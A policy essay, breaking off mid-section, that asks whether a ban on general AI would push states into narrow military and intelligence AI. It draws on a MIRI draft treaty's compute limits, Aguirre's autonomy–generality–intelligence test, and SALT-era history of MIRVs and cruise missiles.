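# If general AI were restricted, would states race in narrow military and intelligence AI instead?

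## What would a restriction on general AI leave states free to build?

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would ban or cap general AI and leave specialised systems legal. The forecast is that states would respond by moving money and engineers into whatever was still permitted, above all autonomous weapons, hacking tools and mass surveillance, and that an arms race in these technologies would replace the one in general AI.

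General AI means AI that performs well across most kinds of cognitive task. Narrow AI is built for one task or domain, such as recognising targets or tracking submarines. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, traces the difference to training. Developers train a narrow system for one job and must retrain it for any other, so a chess program may make surprising moves but will only ever play chess. A general system picks up abilities that nobody trained it for. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 learned chiefly by predicting text, yet on release it matched typical human performance on bar exams.

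Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, by Aguirre's figures. Because training compute is a total rather than a speed, a small cluster of chips can reach a given number by running for longer.

An agreement that limits some weapons leaves others permitted. Displacement is the effort that states put into the permitted weapons only because of the limit.

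### A treaty that counts computation

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, defined as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would halt development well short of that point, before anyone builds general AI that could automate AI research. Since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the treaty would limit computation as a stand-in for capability.

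Under Article IV of the draft, each party agrees not to train any model with more than 10^24 FLOP or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. Further training of existing models is limited to 10^23 FLOP. A run above 10^22 FLOP needs a report in advance, with access to all the code and data, and then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP have no oversight.

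These ceilings are low for general AI. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by the middle of that year. Narrow AI can be far smaller. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, according to Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. That is roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fiftieth of the level at which the draft treaty first requires a report. If military target recognisers are about that size, inspectors would never notice most of them.

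The draft similarly requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A defence laboratory could therefore train small narrow models on undeclared chips without breaking any rule.

Article VIII also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Application-specific research stays legal, and the draft encourages it in areas such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. The treaty's technical body may grant exceptions to the training limits, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

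### What the draft leaves to armies and intelligence agencies

The examples of exempt work are all civilian, but no article bans or exempts military AI as such. Like a tumour detector, a missile-guidance system is legal because it serves one application and does not advance general capability. In their notes, Scher and colleagues list spellcheck and image recognition as obviously safe technologies that the definition of AI should leave out, but drones also use image recognition to find tanks.

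The text mentions armies and intelligence agencies mainly as owners of data centres. Article VII allows different monitoring for sites that matter to national security, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. According to the notes, some agencies may want no monitoring at all, but somebody must still verify that no dangerous AI work is happening at these sites. Unequal treatment could also damage the agreement if parties thought it unfair, according to the notes.

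Two other articles depend on military and intelligence power. Article XII lets a party sabotage, seize or destroy another state's AI hardware, as a last resort, to prevent superintelligence. Under Article X, the parties watch one another with satellites, signals interception and cyber operations. A government that took these provisions seriously would have a new reason to want better satellite-image analysis and hacking tools, both of which can be built with narrow AI.

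Appendix C contains the nearest thing to a restraint on military use. It sketches how the United States and China might work up to the treaty in stages, starting with a joint declaration that neither will be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, financial systems, hospitals and elections. Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps a similar pledge in its path to adoption. Such a pledge would restrict only the use of these weapons, so both states could go on building them.

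The treaty leaves this gap because it was written to prevent extinction. Scher and colleagues list wars, cyberattacks and police-state surveillance among the dangers of AI, but they think humanity could probably survive those. They add that a halt would also help with these lesser dangers, including geopolitical destabilisation. The forecast that states would race in narrow military and intelligence AI instead directly challenges that last claim.

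Still, the draft's training limits would apply to everyone, including armed forces. For example, a defence ministry that wanted to train a large narrow model with 10^23 FLOP to combine radar, sonar and satellite data would have to show its code and training data to inspectors from its main rival, who could refuse permission. The ministry could ask for an exception, but the United States and China can each veto one. Armed forces would therefore probably prefer models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, which need no permission.

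The ministry could also use an old general model. The ban applies to new training, so an army could keep running any frontier models (the most capable general models available at the time) it already had when the treaty took effect, provided any large cluster of chips stayed under monitoring. It could also adapt them to military work within the 10^23 limit. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious that the models of that date could speed up the creation of superintelligence much, and they warn that monitoring gets harder the longer a treaty takes to arrive. Delay benefits armed forces, however, because each year without a treaty adds to the general capability they would get to keep.

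### Aguirre's three-part test

Aguirre would restrict AI systems mainly by their properties, with limits on computation as a backstop. He would bar only systems that combine high levels of autonomy (acting without human direction), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them), which is how he defines artificial general intelligence.

Much of the pressure on developers would come from liability. Developers of a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm it caused, even without proof of negligence, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. A developer whose system clearly lacks one of the properties could claim a safe harbour, with ordinary liability and, later, lighter regulation. A self-driving car would qualify because it is autonomous but narrow, as would a highly capable general system that only answers questions, or a general assistant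 too weak to do much damage. Developers would also need licences, and at the highest tier they would have to give quantitative safety guarantees before they built anything.

He also proposes hard caps on computation, initially 10^27 FLOP in total to produce any model's output and 10^20 FLOP per second while the model runs. The first cap is a thousand times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, so it would still allow a great deal of general AI.

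Keep The Future Human discusses weapons only briefly. Its passage on national security says that any AI in weaponry or command-and-control should be trustworthy and secure, and that current AI is neither. This is a standard of quality, so it would permit any weapon that met it. The passage also urges the American government to fund secure software and controllable AI on the scale of the Apollo programme, arguing that giving up the race to general AI would make the country safer.

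By the test alone, an armed drone that finds its own targets would be classed with a self-driving car, since both are autonomous, good at their jobs, and narrow. Aguirre accepts that narrowness does not guarantee safety. He would put an expert virology system in a stricter tier even if it were narrow and passive, and a legislator could extend the same reasoning to weapons. It is less clear that liability would restrain a state at all. The threat of ruinous lawsuits may well deter a company, but a defence ministry has much less to fear from a court if it builds its own system or promises to cover its contractor's losses.

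Neither text goes through a list of military systems, so the entries below are inferences from their rules.

| System | MIRI draft treaty | Aguirre's test |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition, missile guidance | Legal; no oversight below 10^22 FLOP | Legal as narrow AI |
| Drones that select and attack targets unaided | Legal; no rule on autonomy | Legal as narrow AI, despite the autonomy |
| Submarine tracking, satellite-image analysis | Legal; models between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from US and Chinese inspectors | Legal as narrow AI |
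| Face recognition, bulk analysis of communications | Legal; no rule on surveillance | Legal as narrow AI |
| Software that finds and exploits security flaws | Legal within the training limits; a possible pledge against first use on critical infrastructure | Legal while narrow; no safe harbour for a general, expert, autonomous hacker |
| General model that advises commanders | Legal if it predates the treaty, or with approval up to 10^24 FLOP | Legal below the caps if it only advises |

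The two approaches differ most in how they treat the amount of computation used in training. A narrow imagery model trained with 10^25 FLOP would violate the draft treaty unless it received an exception, but it would easily pass the three-part test. A small general agent trained with 10^23 FLOP might get the inspectors' approval but fail the test. Hacking software is probably the hardest entry to classify, and either regime would need a procedure for such cases.

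### The law as it stands

As of October 2026, no binding law or treaty restricts general AI in either of these ways. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI but not to restrict general AI, and the White House accord with leading AI companies is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, and it bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk. Aguirre points out that it does not treat artificial general intelligence or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, and that it exempts military AI. An American executive order of 2023, no longer in force, required developers to report very large training runs but did not stop any. Scher and colleagues also mention a 2024 understanding between the United States and China about AI and the control of nuclear weapons, which covers one military use and does not restrict training. No state has yet had to decide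 how to spend money freed by a ban on general AI, so evidence for the forecast has to come chiefly from older arms agreements.

### Growth, displacement and evasion

If spending on military AI rose after a restriction took effect, that alone would be weak evidence that the restriction caused the increase, because states were already buying military AI and would have bought more without the restriction.

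In a hypothetical case, a state spends $10 billion a year on narrow military AI when a ban on general AI takes effect. That spending would have grown to $14 billion without the ban, but it reaches $16 billion. A before-and-after comparison would show a $6 billion rise, but the ban caused only $2 billion of it. The displacement ratio is the change in spending on permitted AI that the ban caused, divided by the spending it removed from restricted AI. If the ban cut spending on general AI by $8 billion, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that all the money removed from general AI had moved to permitted AI, and a ratio above 1 would mean that the ban had increased total spending.

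Nobody observes the $14 billion, so an analyst has to estimate it from budget plans that predate the ban, the earlier trend, or similar states that stayed outside the agreement. If the rise began before the ban, that suggests earlier growth was continuing, though the ban could still have added to it.

Evasion is secret work on the restricted class of AI, such as a hidden training run above the legal ceiling. Better inspection can catch evasion, but displacement is lawful, so the parties could stop it only by widening the limit. Much of the verification in the MIRI draft is meant to catch covert state projects, but it leaves little margin for error. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. By their table, 1,000 H100s would reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days.

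A state could also break the restriction while appearing to have shifted to narrow military AI. A ministry might train an illegal general model inside a classified programme whose stated purpose is target recognition, at one of the sensitive sites where foreign inspectors get less access. Official budgets would record the money as moving into permitted military AI. To detect the violation, inspectors would need evidence of what the chips were running, or testimony from someone who worked there.

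## Why would limiting one weapon push effort into another?

States might shift effort from the weapons an agreement limits (the restricted class) to those it leaves free (the permitted class) for several reasons, some of which imply a larger shift than others.

Much of the evidence comes from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. SALT I ended in 1972 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that capped the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. The two governments signed SALT II in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it.

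### The rivalry outlasts the treaty

States arm against each other because of a dispute or a fear, and a cap on one weapon leaves that motive in place. SALT I set rough ceilings on the number of weapons, but each side was still under pressure to build better ones, according to Gelber's *Technical Innovation and Arms Control*. Some scholars treat arms industries as a product of political disputes. On that view, governments would have to settle their disputes before they could disarm, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out.

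If persistent rivalry is the cause, how much effort shifts depends on how well permitted weapons can do the job of the restricted ones. A government that wanted general AI mainly to track submarines could fund a narrow tracking model instead. If it wanted general AI to speed up all of its military research, a narrow replacement would be much harder to find.

Displacement can also be the purpose of an agreement. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes recent scholarship arguing that Washington tried to use SALT to limit Soviet advantages, especially in numbers, while keeping its own lead in high technology free of limits. A rule that is identical for both sides can still favour one if it covers the weapons in which the other is stronger. A state behind in general AI but ahead in narrow military AI might therefore be keen to sign a ban on general AI.

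### Money already in the budget

When a treaty cancels a weapons purchase, someone has to decide how to use the money. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* lists savings among the main goals of arms control and adds that states can use the resources to promote security in other ways. A military service that has already been promised a total budget will usually look for another military use for the money before offering to return any of it.

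Research and development (R&D) is a convenient place to put such money. *A Brief Summary and Questions of Arms Control*, the conclusion of a 1980s study of American and Soviet weapons research, notes that very few American legislators argued against R&D requests. This may seem surprising, since R&D answers threats that are distant and uncertain. Congress and the Pentagon did cancel many development programmes, including the B-70 bomber and the Dyna-Soar spaceplane, because of cost, obsolescence or technical failure. According to the same study, they cancelled none for the sake of arms control.

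Armed services may also prefer newer weapons even without a limit. *Quality versus Quantity Arms Races* cites the economist William Rogerson's theory that governments leave the choice of quality to the military because it has the expertise, and that under certain conditions the military then chooses more quality than would be best for the country. A cap on numbers removes the main competing use of the money. After the Vladivostok accord of 1974 limited the number of weapons and carriers, Pentagon officials argued that it increased the need for technical progress because the performance of weapons would now matter most.

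Limiting one weapon can free money for another only if a defence ministry controls that money. If a ban on general AI stopped a private company from building a data centre, the ministry would not get the company's money. The ministry could hire the company's engineers or rent its chips, but it would need its own funds.

### Services, laboratories and contractors

In *Politics over Promise* (1984), Miller describes American arms control policy as a bargain among government departments. The Pentagon's job is to provide weapons, so few of its offices gain from a treaty that restricts them. But presidents need military support for a treaty because senators listen to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Officials therefore often have to win over opponents by, for example, offering a gain in one programme to make up for a loss in another. Those who lose the argument inside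 government can look for ways around the restrictions or take their case to Congress.

*Ratification Premium* formally models part of this bargain. When a dovish president recommends a treaty, sceptics learn little about whether it is safe, because a dove likes treaties anyway. The president can win over figures whom sceptics trust more, and whose endorsement will persuade others, by promising more defence effort in areas the treaty does not cover. A hawkish president can get the same support by promising less, so the same treaty could cause more displacement under a dove than under a hawk.

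Rivalry between military services matters too. *The Urge to Compete* (Gray, 1974) suggests that for many parts of the Pentagon, the real rivals were other services and budget officials, while the Soviet Union served as a general justification. It quotes the American science adviser Jerome Wiesner, who wrote in 1961 that each superpower was "running an arms race with itself". If a treaty capped the air force's missiles, the air force would still want a programme to match the navy's.

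Contractors have a similar interest, since nearly two-thirds of American military R&D money went to private industry in the period covered by *A Brief Summary and Questions of Arms Control*. But sources disagree about whether the people who develop weapons drive the process. Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to Britain's defence minister in the 1960s, thought they did. In his account, laboratory technicians propose a new warhead or missile, and military chiefs pass the idea on as though it were a military need. *A Brief Summary* calls this view "fatuous", because governments hire the scientists and decide what to fund.

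If Zuckerman was right, laboratories will keep proposing permitted weapons until somebody restricts research itself, and he did come to favour a moratorium on military R&D. If governments are in charge, displacement happens only if they agree to fund it. The largest programmes support the second view, since political leaders ordered the development of nuclear weapons in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China. For smaller advances the truth is probably in between, with leaders choosing among weapons that earlier research has made possible. The physicist Kosta Tsipis noted that new weapons often combine technologies that matured separately, as the Polaris submarine combined a portable nuclear reactor with inertial guidance.

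### Hedges and bargaining chips

Any state that accepts a limit has to consider what happens if the other side withdraws. It can hedge by keeping laboratories open, designing replacements and preparing to expand quickly. In 1972 the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, asked Congress for new or faster programmes as a "timely and credible hedge" against the end of the SALT agreements. Gray quotes an assurance from that year's Senate hearings on the agreements that the United States would plan for a rapid build-up beyond their limits in case they collapsed.

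A government can hedge against a treaty's collapse without expecting the treaty to collapse. According to *A Brief Summary*, the Pentagon justified some of its request for missile-defence research by citing the risk that the ABM Treaty would suddenly end. But the official who projected the department's five-year budget assumed that the SALT agreements would last.

Part of this spending still goes to the restricted weapons, because a treaty that limits deployment may allow research. That research is lawful, so it isn't evasion, but it doesn't count as displacement, which covers only work on permitted weapons.

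A bargaining chip is a weapon programme that a government funds at least partly to trade it away in negotiations. The incentive to fund one is strongest between agreements, when the weapons still permitted are likely to be the subject of the next talks. Malcolm Currie, Foster's successor, made a related argument in the 1970s for pursuing promising strategic technologies, partly to convince the Soviet Union that it couldn't win a technical competition and should accept further limits. Bargaining chips could in principle reduce displacement later if negotiators trade them away, but by then each programme has staff and contractors with good reason to oppose the trade.

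### The Brito–Intriligator model

The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator modelled the argument about budgets and bureaucracies mathematically in a 1981 article in *Public Choice*. In their model, defence bureaus choose between buying existing weapons and paying for R&D on new ones. Two theorems give the conditions under which an arms limitation treaty leads to innovation in weapons technology and higher military spending. Brito and Intriligator concluded that treaties like SALT would generally speed up the race to develop better weapons. This could produce new and potentially destabilising weapons, and both countries might end up spending more while being less secure.

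A simpler calculation than their proof shows where such conditions come from. Let *w* be spending on existing weapons, *r* spending on research, and *V(w, r)* their combined military value. A bureau free to choose will move money between them until the last dollar spent on each adds the same value. Suppose a treaty then caps *w* below the level the bureau chose.

Suppose first that the bureau keeps its whole budget and must spend it. If the cap on weapons is below what the bureau planned to buy and research remains legal, research is the only option left, so spending on it rises by exactly the amount cut from weapons. This holds even if the extra research is nearly worthless.

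Now suppose that a legislature sets the budget, and funds research only until another dollar would do more good in civilian use. In that case research grows only if having fewer weapons makes research more valuable, for example because a new weapon could replace the old one. Research on cheaper ways to manufacture the capped missile would shrink instead, because there would be fewer missiles to save money on. For a small cut, each dollar removed from weapons changes research by

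*V*<sub>wr</sub> / *V*<sub>rr</sub> dollars.

Here *V*<sub>rr</sub> is how much the value of another research dollar changes as research grows, and *V*<sub>wr</sub> is how much that value changes with an extra dollar of weapons. Both are negative if research has diminishing returns and can replace weapons, so the result is positive.

Total spending rises if each dollar removed from the limited weapon leads to more than a dollar of spending on its replacement, which can happen when the replacement is less efficient. Suppose a legislature insists on covering the same targets as before, and replacing each dollar of old missiles takes $1.50 of spending on a new weapon. A cap that removes $10 billion of missiles would then add $15 billion of spending on the new weapon, a net increase of $5 billion.

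Both versions assume the goal stays the same after the treaty. If the treaty leads the legislature to think fewer targets need covering, the extra spending may never happen.

### How much of the money moves?

The displacement ratio, or permitted spending gained per dollar of restricted spending removed, depends on what happens to the overall budget. For example, if a military service would otherwise keep spending 70 on missiles and 30 on a permitted class of weapons, a treaty that caps missile spending at 40 removes 30 of restricted spending.

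| What happens to the budget of 100 | Missiles | Permitted class | Change in permitted class | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 100 | 40 | 60 | +30 | 1 |
| The legislature cuts it to 80 | 40 | 40 | +10 | 1/3 |
| A compensation deal raises it to 110 | 40 | 70 | +40 | 4/3 |
| It falls to 65 because the permitted class needed the missiles | 40 | 25 | −5 | −1/6 |

A compensation deal is a promise of other weapons or funds in return for military or legislative support for a treaty. In the third row, the deal makes total spending 10 higher than it would have been without a treaty. In the last row, some of the permitted weapons were useful only alongside the missiles, so the cap reduces both.

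The ratio also changes if the service was already going to move 10 from missiles to the permitted class, for a split of 60 and 40 without a treaty. The treaty then removes only 20 from missiles. If the budget falls to 80, permitted spending is 40, the same as it would have been without the treaty, so the ratio is 0 instead of 1/3.

If a treaty bans something that nobody was going to buy, it removes no spending and the ratio is undefined. The ratio also counts only money, so even a low ratio could be bad if the permitted weapon is cheap and very dangerous.

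### What holds displacement back?

A treaty may make the other side seem less threatening. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* argues that pursuing restraint can create or reinforce better political relations, which then make further restraint easier. Demand for permitted weapons could then fall along with demand for restricted ones, but better relations don't guarantee this. In the mid-1970s, when East-West relations were unusually relaxed, the Soviet government went ahead with programmes including the SS-20 missile, new submarines and large aircraft carriers.

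Legislatures can also keep the money a treaty saves out of the military budget. American military spending fell in real terms between 1971 and 1976, and military R&D fell somewhat with it, according to *A Brief Summary and Questions of Arms Control*. The study attributes the fall to causes unrelated to arms control, and research might have fallen further without SALT I, so the decline is only weak evidence against the idea that all the money SALT I saved went into research. Spending fell much more after the Cold War. American purchases of major weapon systems dropped by about 40 percent from their 1980s peak, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *An Economic Strategy to Control Arms Proliferation*, and allied spending fell even more. But the rivalry had ended by then, so this decline is little evidence of what a treaty could do while a rivalry continues.

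Limiting one weapon can instead hold back a permitted weapon that depends on the same technology, even if the rivalry and the budget are unchanged. For example, much of the research behind the American anti-satellite programme of 1976–82 took place within missile-defence R&D, which produced a homing device that could destroy its target without a nuclear explosion. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences but let a good deal of this research continue. If it had also stopped the research, the anti-satellite programme would have lost one of its main sources of technology. A ban on general AI could similarly hold back narrow military systems if engineers use general models to build them.

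### Did the limit cause the programme?

One test of whether a limit pushed effort into another weapon is whether that weapon's programme started before the limit. A weapon can take many years to develop and deploy, so one that enters service a year after a treaty almost certainly began before it. Even then, the treaty may have led officials to speed up the programme, buy more of the weapon or rescue it from cancellation. States may also shift effort before a treaty is signed, since talks about a single major weapon could last three to six years or longer. A budget plan used as a baseline should therefore predate the talks. For general AI, that would mean recording governments' spending plans for narrow military AI before they start negotiating a ban.

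Whether the programme's advocates cited the limit also matters, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Critics in the 1970s noticed that the Pentagon cited détente and arms control as reasons for more R&D, and that it would surely have asked for more if relations had worsened instead. An official who would have requested the money anyway may cite the treaty because it is the most convincing argument that year. The evidence would be stronger if officials revived a dormant programme after the treaty and private records from the time showed that the treaty was their reason.

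The remaining test is whether similar states outside the agreement built the same weapon. The limit probably had little to do with it if they built it just as fast, but the case for displacement is much stronger if only the parties to the treaty built it. Britain, France and China had nuclear weapons and were not bound by SALT, but they were much smaller powers and were reacting to what the superpowers built. A new weapon might therefore appear in all five countries even if the treaty had caused the superpowers to build it.

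## Did SALT push the superpowers into MIRVs and cruise missiles?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for their long-range nuclear missiles. Over the following years both put more warheads on their missiles. The United States also developed a new kind of cruise missile, and the Soviet Union fielded the SS-20, whose range fell just short of the treaty's definition of an intercontinental missile. The treaty permitted all of this, but these weapons began at different times and for different reasons, so SALT may have caused one and had little to do with another.

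### What SALT I counted

Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I's Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972, and it was to last five years. It limited missile launchers, meaning the underground silos that hold intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the launch tubes on submarines. Neither side could start building new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 or convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. Each could add submarine tubes up to a ceiling if every extra tube replaced an older launcher. *SALT I*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, contains the agreement's full text.

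| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes, operational or under construction in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine tubes allowed, with replacements | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The silo totals come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, since the agreement freezes silos without giving a number. The United States would have had to retire 54 old ICBM launchers to reach 710 tubes (Aerospace Corporation, 2021), so its combined total would have stayed at 1,710.

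Article IV let both sides modernise and replace their missiles. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on a missile or the accuracy of its guidance, and it allowed silo dimensions to increase by 10 to 15 percent. It did not cover bombers, cruise missiles or ICBMs on mobile land launchers. The American delegation had wanted to ban the mobile ICBMs. The delegation dropped this demand to finish the agreement, and instead declared that deploying such missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

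The higher Soviet ceilings compensated for the American lead in technology. According to *SALT II*, a history from the Historical Office of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Washington accepted fewer launchers because it had more warheads and more accurate missiles. The bargain was based on the assumption that the United States would stay ahead in the areas the agreement did not limit. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators in June 1972 that the agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where he thought the United States had a significant advantage.

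### The MIRV ban that failed

The most important of those technologies was the MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and aims each at its own target, so a country can multiply its warheads without building more silos. The historian Kieninger (2016) uses American archives to trace the programme's history in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. President Johnson authorised it in January 1965, partly because MIRVs were a cheap way to add firepower and partly because many warheads could overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The first flight test was on 16 August 1968.

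In the spring of 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was about to lead the SALT delegation, proposed a freeze called "Stop Where We Are". It would have halted new missile launchers, missile defences and MIRV testing together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected. Their representative told the White House's Review Group on 19 June that a MIRV ban meant controlling technology, which was neither feasible nor desirable, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* for that day. Smith answered that the purpose of arms control was to control technology, and that without such control the race could continue and might even cost more.

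Four weeks later, Smith made the point that gives Kieninger's paper its title. Kissinger had asked why anyone should prefer a comprehensive agreement to a limited one. Smith replied that when you leave some weapons open, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and you might fool yourself that you have accomplished something. He added that cheating would be easier to spot if everything were frozen, because any change would be suspicious. Kissinger repeated the argument about permitted weapons in his summing-up, so the administration heard the warning nearly three years before it signed the SALT agreements. Kieninger dates the remark to June in his text, but his footnote places it at a National Security Council meeting on 17 July. The State Department's record, another of the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, confirms the July date but shows that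 Smith was again speaking at the Review Group.

To be verifiable, a MIRV ban also had to stop flight tests before either side had tested enough to trust the weapon. Satellites and radar could observe the tests, but once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile in its silo held one warhead or several. Checking would have required on-site inspectors, whom the Soviet Union had always refused. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of MIRVs on its Minuteman ICBMs and scheduled 21 more for the following year.

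Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs and let the deadline pass. Nixon barred Smith from raising the subject at the first talks, in Helsinki in November 1969, and the Soviet delegation did not raise it either. But the Senate was pressing for restraint, and had voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for both sides to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons, so in April 1970 the White House offered to ban testing and deployment but not production. The offer required on-site inspection, which, by Kieninger's account, Kissinger had included to make sure that Moscow would refuse. Moscow proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, with no inspectors. The United States had nearly finished its tests and could have kept manufacturing MIRVs under its own proposal, while the Soviet proposal would have left the Soviet Union, which had not yet tested them, free to catch up.

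It is unclear whether a serious offer would have worked. Smith had heard that Soviet officials were saying a MIRV test ban could be agreed quickly, but he thought this was probably "irresponsible chit-chat" from people too junior to know. Kieninger calls 1969 a unique opportunity but accepts that nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed to Smith's freeze.

The American lead did not last. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, to defend the agreement. He said the 1,710 permitted American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, or about three and a half each, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. But the Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBMs. Some American intelligence projections gave the Soviet ICBM force as many as 14,000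 warheads by the mid-1980s.

Kissinger had changed his mind by then. In March 1973 he said privately that the United States would face "an unbelievable strategic problem" without limits on Soviet MIRVs. That May he asked Brezhnev to accept a freeze on testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, which would have left only the United States with such weapons. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger later admitted in private that the American position was so cynical it embarrassed him. At Vladivostok in November 1974 the two sides agreed on a common ceiling of 1,320 launchers with MIRVs, high enough to let both continue building.

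### Why MIRVs in silos reward striking first

Missiles with MIRVs in silos are good at destroying other silos and easy for an enemy to destroy. The additional warheads would have mattered less if they had only made retaliation more destructive.

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and one warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying the silo it attacks. If every missile carries a single warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys about 700 silos. The victim still has about 300 missiles and the attacker has none, so attacking first is a poor choice.

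If every missile now carries three warheads, the attacker can send two warheads at each silo by firing 667 missiles. If the two warheads succeed or fail independently, a silo's chance of surviving falls to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. The victim is left with about 90 missiles carrying 270 warheads, while the attacker has 333 missiles and 999 warheads in reserve. Both governments can work this out, and each knows the other can. In a crisis, each would have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles, even if neither wanted a war.

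The result depends on accuracy, which SALT I also did not limit. If each warhead had only a 20 percent chance of destroying a silo, firing two at each silo would leave 64 percent of the silos standing. A heavier warhead can make up for poor accuracy, and Soviet missiles could lift much heavier payloads than American ones. Pentagon officials therefore worried most about new Soviet missiles that combined MIRVs, large payloads and better guidance.

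The incentive to strike first was probably weaker than the silo arithmetic suggests, but it was strong enough to shape budgets and negotiations for the rest of the decade. Submarines at sea would survive an attack on silos, and staff at the National Security Council thought that American submarine missiles would deter a Soviet strike even if every Minuteman became vulnerable. The Joint Chiefs considered such a strike extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the missiles the Soviet Union had in 1972. Officials around the secretary of defense replied that submarine missiles were too weak and inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, so after losing its Minutemen, the United States could retaliate only against cities, and would then lose its own.

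### Did the agreement cause the MIRV build-up?

SALT I cannot have created the American MIRV programme. Johnson authorised it nearly five years before the talks opened in November 1969, and the United States finished its MIRV tests in the summer of 1970, almost two years before the agreement. The Soviet programme also began before the agreement, since the CIA had detected signs of it by June 1969.

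SALT I could still have enlarged either programme by freeing money for it, but it freed little American money because Washington was not planning to build more of the launchers it froze. The United States had stopped at 1,054 ICBMs by 1968. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of briefing notes defending the agreement, acknowledges that the country had no active submarine-missile programme when the talks began, apart from fitting MIRVs to its Poseidon missiles.

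The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day, should even have reduced the demand for MIRVs. It limited each side to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, so American planners no longer had to penetrate a large Soviet missile defence. The MIRV programme continued anyway, which suggests that it had other motives. By Kieninger's account, Nixon wanted to regain nuclear superiority and sought it through better technology because neither Congress nor the public would have paid for a larger missile force. The agreement on launchers did give MIRVs a new political use, because the American lead in warheads helped officials like Haig explain why the Soviet Union was allowed more launchers.

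Displacement is more plausible on the Soviet side, where the freeze may have stopped real construction. Engineers and factories that could no longer build missiles for new silos could build better ones for old silos, as Article IV allowed. In June 1969, before the talks began, American officials estimated that by 1978 the Soviet Union might have eight accurate warheads on each of 400 SS-9s, its heavy ICBMs, or 3,200 in all. At 500 warheads a year from 1974, the Soviet Union would have added about 2,000 in four years. The comparison is crude, partly because officials were using the forecast to argue for a MIRV ban and had reason to choose a high number. Still, it gives no evidence that the Soviet build-up exceeded what Americans had expected without any agreement.

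Some historians blame SALT more heavily. Kieninger writes that SALT I spurred the arms race, and the OSD Historical Office says that the lack of limits on MIRVs and modernisation "exacerbated" it. These judgements make most sense as a comparison with a better treaty. Compared with a ban on MIRVs in 1969, the agreement Nixon signed looks like a damaging failure, which was Smith's point. But to judge whether SALT I displaced competition into other weapons, we have to compare it with no agreement at all, and by that standard it mostly let a competition already under way continue. Military AI that states are already buying when a ban on general AI takes effect would be in much the same position as MIRVs in 1972.

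### The cruise missile of June 1972

A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that flies under power all the way to its target. Both superpowers built them after the Second World War, but by the late 1950s ballistic missiles had replaced them for delivering nuclear weapons at long range. The United States decided to return to cruise missiles within a month of signing SALT I. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, describes the decision as abrupt and unheralded, whereas new American strategic weapons normally followed a long debate about their purpose and how many to buy.

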